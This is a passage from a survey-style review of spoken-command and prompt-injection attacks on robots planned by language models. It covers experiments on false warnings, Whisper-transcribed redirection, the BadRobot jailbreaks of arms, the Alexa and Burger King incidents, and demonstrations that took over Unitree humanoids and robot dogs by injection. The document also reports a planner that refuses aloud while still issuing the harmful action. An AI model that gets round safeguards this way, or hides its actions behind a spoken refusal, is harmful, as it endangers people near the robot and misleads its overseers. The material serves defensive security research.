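How much recognition errors can weaken refusals also depends on how often the planner refuses hazardous orders when the transcript is correct. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* reports that the most cautious of eight systems tested on SafeAgentBench rejected only 10% of the plainly hazardous tasks. Recognition errors could lower that planner's refusal rate by at most 10 percentage points. A planner that refuses 90% of hazardous orders is much safer to begin with, but its refusal rate could fall much further. Manufacturers should therefore test the planner they intend to use with both clean and damaged transcripts.

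Errors can also make a harmful order fail. An order to put bread on the stove fails if the recogniser transcribes "bread" as "bed". The overall risk therefore depends on which errors are common, and simulation can't determine that. Real recognisers tend to confuse words that sound alike, and they make more mistakes with some speakers than with others. Combining the 44% error rate for street names with the results of a simulation would not give a meaningful accident rate, because the two come from different speakers, recognisers and tasks. A better experiment would record people giving a robot ordinary, negated and dangerous orders, then follow each recording through the recogniser and the planner to the final action.

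Jia and Lemon also tried correcting the errors automatically, which reduced the risk only in some cases. Correction from text alone should work best when an error produces a non-word or a phrase that makes no sense. It can't be expected to restore the "don't" when "don't let the dog out" is transcribed as "let the dog out", because the transcript still makes sense.

The order of the steps also matters. If the filter checks the damaged transcript and the planner then works out what the speaker meant, the planner may act on a harmful instruction that wasn't in the text the filter checked. Correcting the transcript first and giving the same text to both would reduce this risk, but the planner could still interpret the text differently from the filter. Checking the finished plan would cover that case too.

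## Experiments on robots planned by language models

Three studies have connected an audio channel, or a stand-in for one, to a language model that plans a robot's actions. Steinberg and Gal wrote false warnings into the text field where their planner received transcribed sound. *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) used software to speak the commands, transcribed the recordings and gave the text to a simulated robot. *BadRobot* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024, a different team from the one that wrote *DolphinAttack*) gave spoken requests to real robot arms. Each study used real parts for some stages between sound and robot action and simulated or left out others.

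| | Steinberg and Gal | Dorzhiev | Zhang and colleagues (*BadRobot*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | None | Synthetic speech, as files | Live speech |
| Speech recogniser | None | Whisper, run once per recording | A commercial service from Baidu |
| Planner | Four real models | One real model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | One real model, GPT-4 Turbo |
| Robot | Simulated controller and computer-generated images | TurtleBot3 in a simulator | Two physical arms |
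| What counted as success | The planner chose to stop | The robot drove to the attacker's destination | The arm carried out a harmful request |

### False warnings in the audio log

Steinberg and Gal simulated a household robot. At each decision, the planner received a picture of the room, the conversation so far, a task such as fetching a baby's bottle, and a log of what the microphone had supposedly picked up. It chose one of 25 functions, which included going to a place, picking something up, stopping, alerting a person and acknowledging a message. The attack added one of 15 short phrases to the log. Eight were commands to stop, in English or Chinese, and seven were reports of a hazard, such as smoke near the battery.

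In this denial-of-service attack, the attacker only wants to keep the robot from working. The text contains nothing harmful that would cause the planner to refuse it. Steinberg and Gal assume that any recogniser would transcribe such common words almost perfectly. This assumption is reasonable for a clear voice nearby, but they didn't test it, and a recogniser set to English might not transcribe a Chinese order at all.

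The four models were Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B and OpenGVLab's InternVL3.5-38B. With no defence, the five most effective phrases stopped the robot in 45% of trials on InternVL, 70% on GPT-5 Nano, 71% on Gemini and 84% on Qwen. Steinberg and Gal chose these five using results from the same experiments, which slightly favours the attack. Across all 15 phrases, the undefended robot stopped in 9.6% to 40.4% of trials, depending on the model, compared with fewer than 0.5% when no phrase was added.

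Orders to stop worked better than false hazard reports. In Steinberg and Gal's pooled results across all models, defences and ways of wiring the robot, the strongest order succeeded in 33.9% of trials and the strongest hazard report in 10.9%. That report described an overheating motor, which the robot couldn't check because its camera showed only the room. A reported spill on the floor, which the camera could contradict, stopped the robot in 2.4% of trials. A second sensor can therefore help a planner reject a false warning, but only if it can detect the reported hazard.

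Adding different warnings made the attack more effective. In a test with the six strongest warning phrases, Gemini stopped in 74.2% of trials after one phrase, 80.0% after the same phrase three times and 98.3% after three different phrases. On InternVL the rates were 38.3%, 29.2% and 79.2%, so repetition weakened the attack. The paper does not state which instructions the planners had in this test, but the rates for one phrase are close to those for undefended planners.

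Steinberg and Gal think the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of the same emergency. A simpler explanation would be that more phrases give more chances of including one that works. Their figures allow a rough check of this. A stop order alone worked in 19.5% of trials and a hazard report in 5.2%. If each phrase acted independently, two stop orders would succeed in

1 − 0.805² ≈ 35%

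of trials, and one phrase of each kind in

1 − 0.805 × 0.948 ≈ 24%.

The measured rates were 28.0% for two stop orders and 31.3% for the mixed pair. The mixed pair did better than the simpler explanation predicts and the two stop orders did worse, which supports Steinberg and Gal's view. Giving more weight to several independent alarms is sound safety engineering, but an attacker can play all of them through one hidden loudspeaker.

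Safety training does not seem to be the main cause. Steinberg and Gal also tested a version of Qwen from which other developers had removed the internal features associated with refusing requests. It stopped in 14.5% of trials, compared with 13.8% for the ordinary version. The weakness may come from a general tendency to follow instructions, although they made this comparison on only one model.

### How the robot receives its owner's orders

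Steinberg and Gal compared their three ways of wiring a robot's inputs. The table shows the share of trials in which the robot stopped, pooled across all 15 phrases and seven sets of instructions.

| Planner | Owner and other speech share one log | Log labels the owner as verified and others as unknown | Owner's orders arrive separately as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.1% | 10.4% | 3.9% |
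| GPT-5 Nano | 6.7% | 6.5% | 2.2% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 11.8% | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 12.2% | 14.0% | 3.0% |

Speaker labels clearly helped only InternVL. Gemini and Qwen stopped slightly more often when the log marked the warning as coming from an unknown speaker. This is discouraging for designs that simply pass the result of speaker verification to the planner, because the label may have little effect on the planner's decisions.

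The separate text channel gave the lowest rate for every model, but the paper describes this setup inconsistently. In the methods section, the owner types and the attack arrives in the audio log. In the discussion, the attack is part of the owner's typed message. If the discussion is right, the results show only that a warning has less effect outside the audio log, not that a separate channel for the owner protects the robot.

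### Telling the planner to distrust audio

Each model ran with seven sets of instructions. One told the planner to expect messages from the microphone and contained no defence. The other six each added a rule for handling those messages. The next table covers the five most effective phrases and averages the results across the four models. A hard stop means the planner chose the stop function. Disruption includes hard stops and two less obvious ways of losing time.

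| Rule given to the planner | Hard stops | Any disruption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 72.1% |
| Act only on the registered owner's voice | 57.8% | 69.5% |
| Check the warning against the camera image | 30.6% | 49.7% |
| Continue cautiously and alert the owner instead of stopping | 24.2% | 53.0% |
| Work through four checks before stopping | 22.0% | 42.3% |
| Treat all audio as unreliable | 11.7% | 40.9% |
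| Require three consistent warnings within five seconds | 9.1% | 40.9% |

The rule about the owner's voice did little because the planner received text and could not compare voices. Hard stops on Qwen rose from 84% to 94% with this rule. The camera rule cut hard stops on Gemini from 71% to 13% but raised them on InternVL from 45% to 71%. A manufacturer therefore can't assume that an instruction that works on one planner will work on its successor.

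Requiring three warnings gave the lowest average, but an attacker who knows the rule can play three warnings. The rule would also make the robot ignore a person who shouts "stop" once and may not have time to repeat it.

### Hard stops and disruption

Steinberg and Gal introduced the disruption rate because a planner can avoid stopping and still not get on with its task:

disruption rate = (hard stops + false alerts to a person + acknowledgements) / trials

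The hard-stop and disruption rates differed most when Qwen was told to treat all audio as unreliable. With the five strongest phrases, Qwen made a hard stop in only 10% of trials but acknowledged the warning in another 88%, for a disruption rate of 98%. A typical acknowledgement mentioned the warning and stated that Qwen would continue with the owner's instructions.

The 98% disruption rate overstates the phrases' effect, because Qwen often acknowledged messages even without an attack. Steinberg and Gal calculate that the phrases added 31.5 percentage points, which implies a rate of 66.5% without them. Elsewhere they give a rate of at most 59.8% without an attack, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

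An acknowledgement also uses up only one of the robot's decisions. If an attacker plays a warning before every tenth decision and the robot acknowledges each one, it loses about a tenth of its working time. Only near-constant warnings would keep it from doing any work. A hard stop may last until somebody restarts the robot, so there is a large practical difference between the two that is lost when they are counted as equal.

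The disruption rate may even count a sensible response as a failure. When the owner's orders and other speech were in one log, a reported gas leak caused a hard stop in 5.0% of trials but disruption in 59.0%, averaged over the models and all seven sets of instructions. The difference is due to alerts and acknowledgements, and alerting someone would be right if the leak were real.

Still, the disruption measure is useful because counting only hard stops would make one defence look much more effective than it was. Steinberg and Gal ran four-turn conversations in which the planner could refer to its earlier replies. With no defence, the injected phrases caused hard stops in 24% to 87% of turns, depending on the model. Telling the planner to distrust audio lowered this to between 0% and 16.5%, but 31% to 79% of turns still involved some disruption.

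### Ignoring false alarms and obeying real ones

The same rule made the planners ignore real hazards, which were also simulated in this study. The response rate fell below 7% on all four models and to 0.6% on GPT-5 Nano. GPT-5 Nano also resisted the attack best under this rule, with hard stops in 1.7% of trials, because it ignored both true and false warnings.

Better wording can't solve this when a real "stop" and a false one reach the planner as the same text. If the planner stops with probability p when it receives that text, it follows a share p of both the real and the false orders, so any change that makes it follow more real orders also makes it follow more false ones.

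The best choice then depends on how common real warnings are. Let q be the share of such warnings that are genuine, H the harm from ignoring a genuine one, and D the cost of stopping for a false one. Stopping is better when

qH > (1 − q)D, or equivalently q > D/(D + H).

If ignoring a real warning is 99 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily, the robot should stop as long as more than 1% of warnings are genuine. This is a reason for most robots near people to stop, despite the interruptions. However, an attacker can lower q, the share of warnings that are genuine, by sending false ones. After 200 false warnings for every real one, q is about 0.5%, and by this formula the robot should ignore them all, including the next real one. Steinberg and Gal point out that human operators also learn to ignore alerts after receiving many false ones.

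The robot needs evidence from outside the text to resolve this conflict. Steinberg and Gal recommend voice checks before the planner, hardware safety cut-outs, and safety classifiers that run outside the language model, but they tested none of these. A visitor whose hand is in the robot's way should be able to stop it, but a voice check could reject the command because the visitor has probably never enrolled a voice.

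A robot could therefore let anyone stop it, but let only an authorised person restart it or give it a new task. Xiao and Cossovich's wheelchair-mounted arm lets anyone stop it, using a separate "stop" detector. This design accepts false stops so that the robot never has to judge whether a warning is true. That works well for an arm holding a cup, but less well for a robot supporting someone's weight, because stopping halfway might itself injure the person.

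### Synthetic speech and a simulated robot

Dorzhiev's experiment includes the speech and the recogniser that Steinberg and Gal left out. A speech program read one harmless command and three attacks aloud, and the small "base" version of Whisper transcribed each recording once. The attacks mentioned the zone where the robot was supposed to go and then directed it to another. The planner received each transcript 30 times, and its answers controlled a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot common in research.

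Two of the attacks sent the robot to the wrong zone in all 30 runs, and the third did so in 29. The remaining run failed because the planner's answer took more than eight seconds. The harmless command never sent the robot to the wrong zone.

The 30 runs show how consistently the planner responded to one transcript. Whisper received the recordings as files, so the experiment didn't test how often the attack would work through a microphone. The sample of speech was three attacks, all in one synthetic voice.

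The word error rate of 91.7% for the third attack's transcript exaggerates the damage. Dorzhiev concludes from it that even severe transcription damage doesn't prevent the attack, but the transcript lost the markings around the command and kept the words that named the new destination. The calculation evidently counted a word as wrong if a comma or full stop attached to it had changed, because another transcript had a rate of 16.7% although it differed from the original only in punctuation.

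The harmless recording lost more of its content, with a word error rate of 66.7%, because Whisper left out the whole second clause. The robot still went to the right place because the first clause named the destination. If the destination had been in the second clause, the same kind of error might have left the robot with no usable command.

Speech can also weaken attacks that work as text. Dorzhiev gave five planners written versions of the same three types of attack, 100 times each. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B never followed the plainly worded redirection, but they always followed the two versions that used a line break or special markers to resemble a system message. A line break can't be spoken, and Whisper turned the markers into ordinary words. These two planners might therefore not follow the spoken versions, but Dorzhiev tested speech only on DeepSeek.

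With DeepSeek, by contrast, the attack seems to have worked better after transcription. The version with special markers succeeded in 29 of 30 transcribed runs, compared with 61% of the written runs. Timeouts in 15% of the written runs explain part of the gap. Whisper may also have helped the attacker by turning an oddly formatted message into a normal-looking command.

The planner may not have done anything wrong in these runs. People often name one place and then correct themselves, and an owner who did so would want the robot to go to the second place. Dorzhiev also built a text filter, and one of its rules blocks every message that names both zones. That rule would block an owner's corrections too. The robot's main weakness was that it accepted orders from any voice.

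In a separate test, Dorzhiev gave the planner false readings from the robot's distance sensor. In all 90 attack runs, the robot turned or stopped as the attacker intended. This attack requires access to the robot's internal network, so an attacker who controls only sound could not carry it out, and someone with that access could send movement commands directly. The result is still relevant to using other sensors to check spoken orders, because the planner acted on an implausible description of the robot's surroundings. A robot that relies on such checks may need separate software to perform them.

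### Spoken requests to real robot arms

*BadRobot* is the only one of the three studies that used live speech and physical robots. It was released in 2024 and published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Baidu's recogniser transcribed what a person said, the planner produced a spoken reply and a list of actions, and a robot arm carried out the actions. The success rates are mainly of historical interest because GPT-4 Turbo is now several generations old.

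Zhang and colleagues used jailbreaking, which means phrasing a request so that a model does something it would normally refuse. They did not attack the recogniser, which transcribed ordinary speech from someone with the same access as any other user. Their three methods were giving the planner a villainous role, insisting that it output an action, and describing a harmful act in harmless-sounding terms.

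The team made 35 attempts with each method, covering seven kinds of harm, including injury, fraud and sabotage. The arms carried out the harmful request in 68.57% of attempts on average, compared with 22.85% (8 of 35) when people asked for it directly. In the team's larger test without a physical robot, the three methods had averaged about 71% on the same planner. Adding a speech recogniser and a real arm therefore seems to have reduced the success rate only slightly, although the physical test was too small to measure the difference reliably.

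Five types of jailbreak written for chatbots succeeded in 1% to 14% of attempts, compared with 25% for direct requests. The jailbreaks did worse because they tended to make the model abandon its role as a robot controller. Long jailbreaks are also poorly suited to speech, because the system may start to respond if the speaker pauses between sentences before completing the request.

The researchers also found that the planner could refuse in its spoken reply and still put the harmful movement in its list of actions. A person listening to the robot would think it had declined. A safety check that covered only the reply would also miss the movement, so the check has to cover the actions.

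Zhang and colleagues tried comparing the planner's reply with its actions, using a different model, LLaVA-1.5. The comparison lowered the success rate from 36% to 21% for the method of insisting on an action. The rate for requests phrased in harmless-sounding terms fell only from 60% to 58%, because the planner agreed to those requests and its reply matched its actions.

### Ultrasound and adversarial audio

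None of the three studies used inaudible commands or adversarial audio. Research on models that turn sensor input directly into movement has begun to include ultrasound aimed at a microphone, along with lasers and electromagnetic interference. Researchers use simulation to find suitable attacks before trying them on real equipment. However, no published study appears to have tested inaudible commands or adversarial audio on a physical robot with a separate planner that works from a transcript.

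The closest experiments with language models, in *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), targeted software agents and a commercial phone instead of robots. They tested commands hidden under a user's own speech, with ultrasound among the methods. An October 2026 survey by Wang, Kang and colleagues, *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions*, found a similar gap in research on audio-based agents in general. Researchers have studied attacks on the sound, the model and the tools, but have seldom followed one attack from speech to its effect in the outside world.

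## Incidents and public demonstrations with products in use

In 2017, a news presenter and a hamburger advertisement each set off voice assistants in viewers' homes. Since late 2025, security researchers have used speech to take over or misdirect commercial robots in public demonstrations. The speech in these cases was audible, and none of them depended on a recognition error.

### The dollhouse and the Whopper

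In January 2017, a San Diego news programme covered a six-year-old girl in Texas who had ordered a dollhouse and four pounds of cookies through her parents' Amazon Echo. The presenter said he loved the girl's remark, "Alexa ordered me a dollhouse." According to The Register's *TV anchor says live on-air 'Alexa, order me a dollhouse'* (2017), viewers then complained that their own Echos had tried to order dollhouses.

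The presenter's sentence was a statement about the past, so either the recogniser missed the end of "ordered", or it transcribed the word correctly and the software still treated the sentence as a command. A transcript filter might have helped in the second case, but in the first the transcript would have looked like a normal request to buy a toy.

Nobody seems to have counted the affected devices. Fortune (2017) put the number of people who reported the problem at "a handful", while The Register wrote of plenty of complaints. The rate of accidental activation can't be calculated from complaints alone, because it also depends on how many Echos were within earshot of the programme and how many owners didn't notice that theirs had activated.

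It is also doubtful that anyone received an unwanted dollhouse. Snopes (2017) looked for such orders a month later and found none confirmed. The Echo asked for a spoken "yes" before completing a purchase, so the broadcast could start an order but a person at home would have had to finish it. This question protects well against a television, which is unlikely to play a "yes" at the right moment, but would be weaker protection against someone who prepared a recording that included the answer.

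Amazon had already responded to the girl's own order. Gizmodo reported that voice purchasing was on by default, but owners could turn it off or protect it with a code, and Amazon would take back accidental purchases of physical goods for free. These measures limited the harm from a mistaken order but didn't stop the Echo from responding to a television. That approach is reasonable for shopping but less useful for a robot, because a broken glass or a burn can't be undone.

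Burger King deliberately triggered Google Home speakers with a 15-second advertisement released on 12 April 2017, in which an actor asked, "OK Google, what is the Whopper burger?" According to International Business Times UK's *Google blocks Burger King's new ad from hijacking voice-activated Google Home devices*, speakers within earshot read out the burger's Wikipedia entry, as did Android devices with voice search enabled. Burger King had recently replaced the entry with advertising copy. Other people then edited it too, so some speakers listed rat and toenail clippings among the ingredients.

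Google had no part in the advertisement and blocked it about three hours after its release. IOL's *Burger King ad threatens to renew debate* (2017) reports that after the block, the speakers still lit up when the advertisement played, so they were still responding to the wake phrase, but they stayed silent. They still answered the same question when a user asked it.

Google therefore can't have been blocking the words alone. PYMNTS's *Google Home Activated By Burger King Ad* repeats The Verge's suggestion that Google used a sound clip from the advertisement, presumably to detect that particular recording. This would be the simplest kind of audio filter, and unlike a transcript filter, it still let people ask about a Whopper.

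Burger King aired slightly different versions of the advertisement that evening, and Fortune (2017) reported in April that they got past the block and set off the speakers again. A block that matches a known recording does not stop new ones. Liveness detection could in principle have rejected every version, but it would need to work in ordinary living rooms without rejecting the owner.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm and near-harm from AI systems, lists the dollhouse story under "Amazon Alexa Responding to Environmental Inputs". The report it reproduces mentions an earlier case from 2014, in which a television advertisement caused trouble with Microsoft's Xbox.

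### Three demonstrations with robots

The demonstrations with robots are harder to interpret, because each combined speech with other methods.

| Event | What speech achieved | What other methods achieved |
|---|---|---|
| GEEKCon, a hacking competition in Shanghai, late 2025 | Full control of a humanoid connected to the internet | Short-range radio spread the attack to a second robot that was offline |
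| 39C3, a hacker congress in Hamburg, December 2025 | Full access to a humanoid's operating system, through its language-model agent | Radio flaws gave control to attackers nearby; a flaw in the maker's cloud service exposed other connected robots; altered software enabled powerful punches |
| Black Hat USA, a security conference, August 2026 | More aggressive behaviour from a four-legged robot | A printed code changed its behaviour; separate flaws affected its updates, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth |

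A public demonstration proves that an attack worked at least once on a named product. This is worth knowing, because a manufacturer can no longer dismiss the attack as theoretical. But it gives no success rate, since the team can rehearse, choose the conditions and show its best attempt. If an attack works one time in ten, a team that tries it 20 times has a probability of

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

of succeeding at least once. An attack with that success rate might still suit someone who is alone with a robot overnight, but not someone who has to keep speaking to it in front of its owner.

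### Taking over a humanoid by voice

The fullest account of the Shanghai event is a 2025 blog post by Fanatical Futurist, *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command*. Qu Shipei and Xu Zikai of the security research company DARKNAVY attacked a humanoid robot that cost about 100,000 yuan ($14,200), made by the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. By talking to the robot, they exploited a flaw in its built-in language-model agent and gained full control. The robot then infected a second one over a short-range radio link in less than three minutes. At the end, a hacked robot walked up to a mannequin and punched it to the ground.

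Other press accounts add little, and some draw on others. Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands* quotes Interesting Engineering, which credits the business news service Yicai. But Yicai's English article of 17 December, *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025), describes a different demonstration and doesn't mention speech.

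The team's own account is better evidence. Qu and Xu presented their work again at 39C3 in Hamburg, with their DARKNAVY colleague Xuangan Xiao. In the abstract of that talk, *Skynet Starter Kit*, they report that a single spoken or typed sentence got past the restrictions on the robot's agent and led to full control of its operating system. Because the Shanghai and Hamburg demonstrations come from one team working on one manufacturer's robots, the second does not independently confirm the first.

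heise online's *39C3* explains why one sentence could do so much. The robot, a Unitree G1, uses a ChatGPT model to interpret what people say and turn it into actions. The researchers used prompt injection to make the model run commands on the robot's own computer with the highest level of access. From there they could view the video from the camera in its head.

This goes beyond the controlled experiments with robot planners, where the worst result was a harmful or unwanted action from the robot's usual repertoire. An attacker with full access to the operating system isn't limited to those actions and could probably turn off any safety check that runs on the same computer. If a planner can only choose from fixed skills, like the Japanese household robot's, a successful injection could still send the robot to the wrong room, but it couldn't give the attacker control of the computer.

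An instruction to run system commands is unusual for a household robot, unlike "open the left gripper", so a transcript filter could detect it. Speaker verification might have blocked the instruction if a stranger spoke it, but it would not have blocked the same instruction if someone typed it.

In the most far-reaching version of the attack, Qu and colleagues combined the injection with a flaw in Unitree's cloud service to reach any of the company's robots that was connected to the internet. A remote attacker can't speak into a robot's microphone, so the injected sentence presumably arrived as text rather than speech, in which case a check on the microphone wouldn't stop it.

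### The flaws that did not need speech

Much of the 39C3 talk covered ordinary security failures. According to heise online, the G1's radio remote control used no encryption and only weak authentication, and the password for remote access was often easy to derive from the serial number. In a recorded demonstration, the team steered a G1 by radio without having touched it or known its pairing password.

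The punches at 39C3 also depended on something other than speech, in this case altered software. The researchers spent two weeks working through the protected control software of a cheaper G1 model, then changed it to unlock movements that Unitree had disabled. After that, the robot hit a test dummy when it received a codeword, which may have been spoken aloud. Fanatical Futurist's account of Shanghai does not explain how the robot received the order to punch or whether its software had also been altered, so the blow to the mannequin is poor evidence of what speech alone can do.

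Qiao's article shows that the microphone may make little difference to the final result of an attack. Qu took control of a Unitree humanoid in front of the reporter. After about a minute, a light on the robot's head turned from blue to red, and the robot stopped responding to its controller and rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist. Xiao described two stages, gaining control remotely and then bypassing the official controller to drive the motors directly.

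The spread from one robot to another in Shanghai was also a software problem. Fanatical Futurist says the robots were linked by NFC, the technology behind contactless payment, but the team's abstract for 39C3 lists Bluetooth and other radio systems, not NFC. Other researchers had already published an attack called UniPwn that could take over fleets of Unitree robots. IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* recommends turning off Bluetooth and using an isolated Wi-Fi network, but neither step would stop someone from speaking to the robot.

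Unitree told the DARKNAVY team that it could fix the radio flaw only in its next generation of hardware. The robots it has already sold therefore remain exposed, including more than 50,000 G1s, according to the researchers. Qiao reports that Unitree set up a security department in the second half of 2025, while two competitors, Deep Robotics and EngineAI, had not yet done so. None of these accounts mentions a fix for the language-model agent, which Unitree should be able to change without new hardware.

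### Speech as part of the surroundings

The Black Hat demonstration came from a different team, BT6, and used a different robot, Unitree's four-legged Go2. The planners were Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0. *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026) describes the attack, which BT6 named Kinetic Prompt Injection. The team used only the robot's own camera and microphone, without breaking into the controller, stealing a password or changing the robot's software.

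In the sound experiment, people spoke near the robot, and the planner treated their phrases as part of the situation and could then choose more aggressive behaviour. BT6 compared the robot's actions before, during and after the speech, which makes it more likely that the speech caused the change. Antipov does not report the number of trials, the distance or the noise level. A comparison with harmless chatter would show whether the content of the phrases mattered or whether any nearby speech could have the same effect.

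In Antipov's article, a Unitree robot dog noticeably changed its behaviour after reading a QR code in front of the camera with an instruction to find a particular person, run up and jump. The instruction wasn't spoken, and Antipov doesn't report that the robot injured anybody. The Russian headline, which means roughly "A hack? No, they just talked, and the Unitree robot dog attacked a person", therefore claims more than the text supports.

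Antipov doesn't specify whether BT6 sent the planners audio or text, so it is also unclear whether a transcript existed for a filter to check. The article doesn't give the planner's standing instructions either. In Steinberg and Gal's simulations, standing instructions strongly affected how robots responded to false warnings.

BT6 sorts the resulting failures into three classes. In the first, an outside instruction makes the robot move against its task or its safety rules. In the second, an attacker supplies so much of the context that they in effect replace the operator. In the third, earlier context makes the robot ignore, delay or reinterpret what the operator says next. The third may be the most dangerous, because the operator's "stop" could fail even if the microphone and recogniser worked perfectly. A separate stop detector like the one on Xiao and Cossovich's arm would still work.

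BT6 found that the Go2's software contains a skill named attack_people and a command that turns off obstacle avoidance. The skill's name doesn't prove what it does, but a manufacturer could prevent planners from calling either function. This would help whether the instruction came from a voice, a QR code or a planner's mistake. BT6 also found flaws in the robot's update process and its Wi-Fi and Bluetooth connections, which an attacker could exploit without a spoken command.

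Penn Engineering's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* mentions an earlier stunt with a robot built on the same platform. A YouTuber gave a voice command to the Thermonator, a robot dog with a flamethrower, and got it to shoot flames at him. He was operating the robot himself, so only a check on the command or the action could have prevented this.

### Injuries and malicious use

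Robots in use have hurt people, but public accounts seldom establish why. Xu told Qiao that an out-of-control robot had injured the foot of someone at his company. He also described a four-legged robot that slammed into children at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2025. Neither account gives a cause. It could have been an attack, a software fault, a misheard order or an operator's mistake, so neither incident is evidence about spoken commands.

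None of the incidents and demonstrations described here involved a criminal using hidden audio. The Burger King advertisement came closest to real misuse, because it took over other people's devices without permission, but it did this openly and for publicity. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen's survey found only laboratory attacks, but it stops at 2019, before robots had language-model planners.

A lack of reports would be weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. Thousands of people could hear the Burger King advertisement and work out why their speakers had responded. The owner of a robot that received an ultrasonic command would hear nothing and would probably assume the robot had malfunctioned. If the robot kept only transcripts, its log would show a normal command.

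Keeping a short recording of each command would let an investigator check for the low-frequency distortion that ultrasound leaves, or hear whether a stranger or a television was speaking. But many owners may not want recordings from inside their homes to be stored.

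## How far voice-assistant results carry over to robots

No published study has followed an inaudible or hidden command all the way to a robot's movement. Any estimate of how likely such an attack is to work therefore has to combine findings about phones and smart speakers with separate findings about robots' microphones and planners.

A spoken command produces the movement an attacker wants if five steps succeed in order. With an invented figure for each step, the chance that all five succeed is

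0.8 × 0.9 × 0.97 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.39

| Step | Invented figure | What studies have measured |
|---|---|---|
| The sound arrives at the microphone | 0.8 | Attacks on phones and smart speakers, not on robots |
| The recogniser outputs the wanted transcript | 0.9 | Attacks on phones and smart speakers; on robots, ordinary speech only |
| The filter passes it | 0.97 | Simulated robots with written harmful instructions |
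| The planner accepts it | 0.8 | Simulated and real robots with written instructions |
| The action succeeds | 0.7 | Simulated robots and a small test on real arms, mostly in combination with the planner's step |

Each figure is the chance that a step succeeds once all the earlier steps have succeeded. The 0.97, for example, applies only to commands that the recogniser transcribed as the attacker wanted. Multiplying results from unrelated experiments would therefore not give the risk for any real robot. But the chain shows how much a difference between robots and voice assistants could matter.

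### Microphones

Microphones other than those in phones can also turn ultrasound into speech. According to the survey *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023), the DolphinAttack team exploited the same distortion in electret condenser microphones, which are common in headsets. Choosing a different ordinary microphone therefore probably won't protect a robot. This is an inference, because the team didn't attack any robots.

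Microphone placement probably makes a robot harder to attack. *Building for Speech* (Addlesee, Papaioannou and Lemon, 2023) reports that social robots typically have four microphones, commonly on top of the head, and that the robot's body often blocks speech from someone behind it or in a wheelchair. In one assisted-living facility, researchers had to listen to users through a door left ajar because the robot's microphones couldn't pick them up reliably. *Failures and repairs in human-robot communication* (Förster and Holthaus, 2025) adds that some robots have microphones behind covering materials.

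*PEBRE* (2026) reports measurements of the built-in microphone on Pepper, a humanoid robot that many research groups use. With a sound source 1 m away, the microphone's signal was about 5 dB stronger than the noise in the main speech frequencies (about 3 times the energy), compared with 14 to 16 dB (25 to 40 times) for two external microphones. Pepper's microphone was also less sensitive above 2 kHz. The measurements stopped at 10 kHz, so its response to ultrasound is unknown.

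Sugawara and colleagues note that physical barriers weaken ultrasound, so a cover over a robot's microphones would probably do the same, and an opaque cover could block a laser. How much protection this gives on a real robot is unknown. Poor microphones may be a bigger problem for owners than for attackers, because an attacker can choose where to put a loudspeaker, while an owner in a wheelchair can't speak from above the robot's head.

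Addlesee and colleagues recommend more microphones, spread around the robot's body. These would pick up an attacker's speech from more directions, but they would also let an audio filter compare sound levels at different points, which can reveal ultrasound.

The laboratory results apply most directly to robots that contain a voice assistant. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) describe two such robots in *Casting Everything to Online API Services?*: temi, a wheeled home and office robot with Amazon's Alexa built in, and Amazon's Astro, which uses Alexa for all its spoken interaction. Findings about how Alexa handles a command should largely hold for these robots, though their microphones and bodies differ from those of an Echo speaker.

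### Noise from motors and fans

A smart speaker is nearly silent while it waits for a command, but a robot has fans and motors close to its microphones, and these make what engineers call ego-noise. *Child Speech Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) compares recordings of children from the built-in microphone of NAO, a small humanoid robot, with recordings from a portable microphone and a studio microphone. Three recognisers produced significantly worse transcripts from NAO's microphone than from the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. The paper attributes the worse results to the nearby motor and ventilation.

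If motor noise halved the chance of a correct transcript from 0.9 to 0.45, the attack's overall chance of success would fall from about 0.39 to about 0.20. The halving, like the earlier figures, is invented. Experiments have measured how much a robot's own noise impairs recognition of ordinary speech, but not of ultrasonic commands or adversarial audio. The noise would probably impair recognition of adversarial audio most.

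A robot's motor noise interferes more with a spoken command when the speaker is farther away. *Minimizing Acoustic Noise* (2025), a study of four-legged robots, uses the standard rule that sound in open air falls by 6 dB each time the distance from its source doubles. If a robot's motors produce 55 dB at its own microphone and a person's voice arrives at 65 dB from 1 m away, the voice is 10 dB louder than the motors. From 4 m away, the same voice arrives at about 53 dB, 2 dB quieter than the motors, whose distance from the microphone hasn't changed.

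A robot's controller can be designed to make it quieter. *Human-Centered Development of Guide Dog Robots* (2025) reports an average of 50 dB for a walking robot with such a controller. Software can also remove some of the noise. *Partially Adaptive Multichannel Joint Reduction of Ego-noise and Environmental Noise* (2023) explains that motor noise has a regular structure because joints can move only in limited ways, so a program can learn to recognise it. However, Addlesee and colleagues point out that such programs also suppress some of the user's speech.

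An attacker could avoid most of the noise by waiting until the robot stands still. An attacker with the same model of robot could also record its motors and compute adversarial audio that still works over their noise, much as researchers already allow for echoes. Both are inferences that nobody appears to have tested. The owner has less choice about when to speak, since "stop" is most urgent when the robot is moving and therefore loud.

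### Movement and changing distance

Most laboratory tests used stationary targets. A moving robot would make a laser attack much harder, because the beam has to stay on a small opening. Its movement would also keep changing the echoes that can distort adversarial audio. But a robot that patrols a house may pass within a metre of a hidden ultrasonic transmitter too weak to reach a smart speaker across the room.

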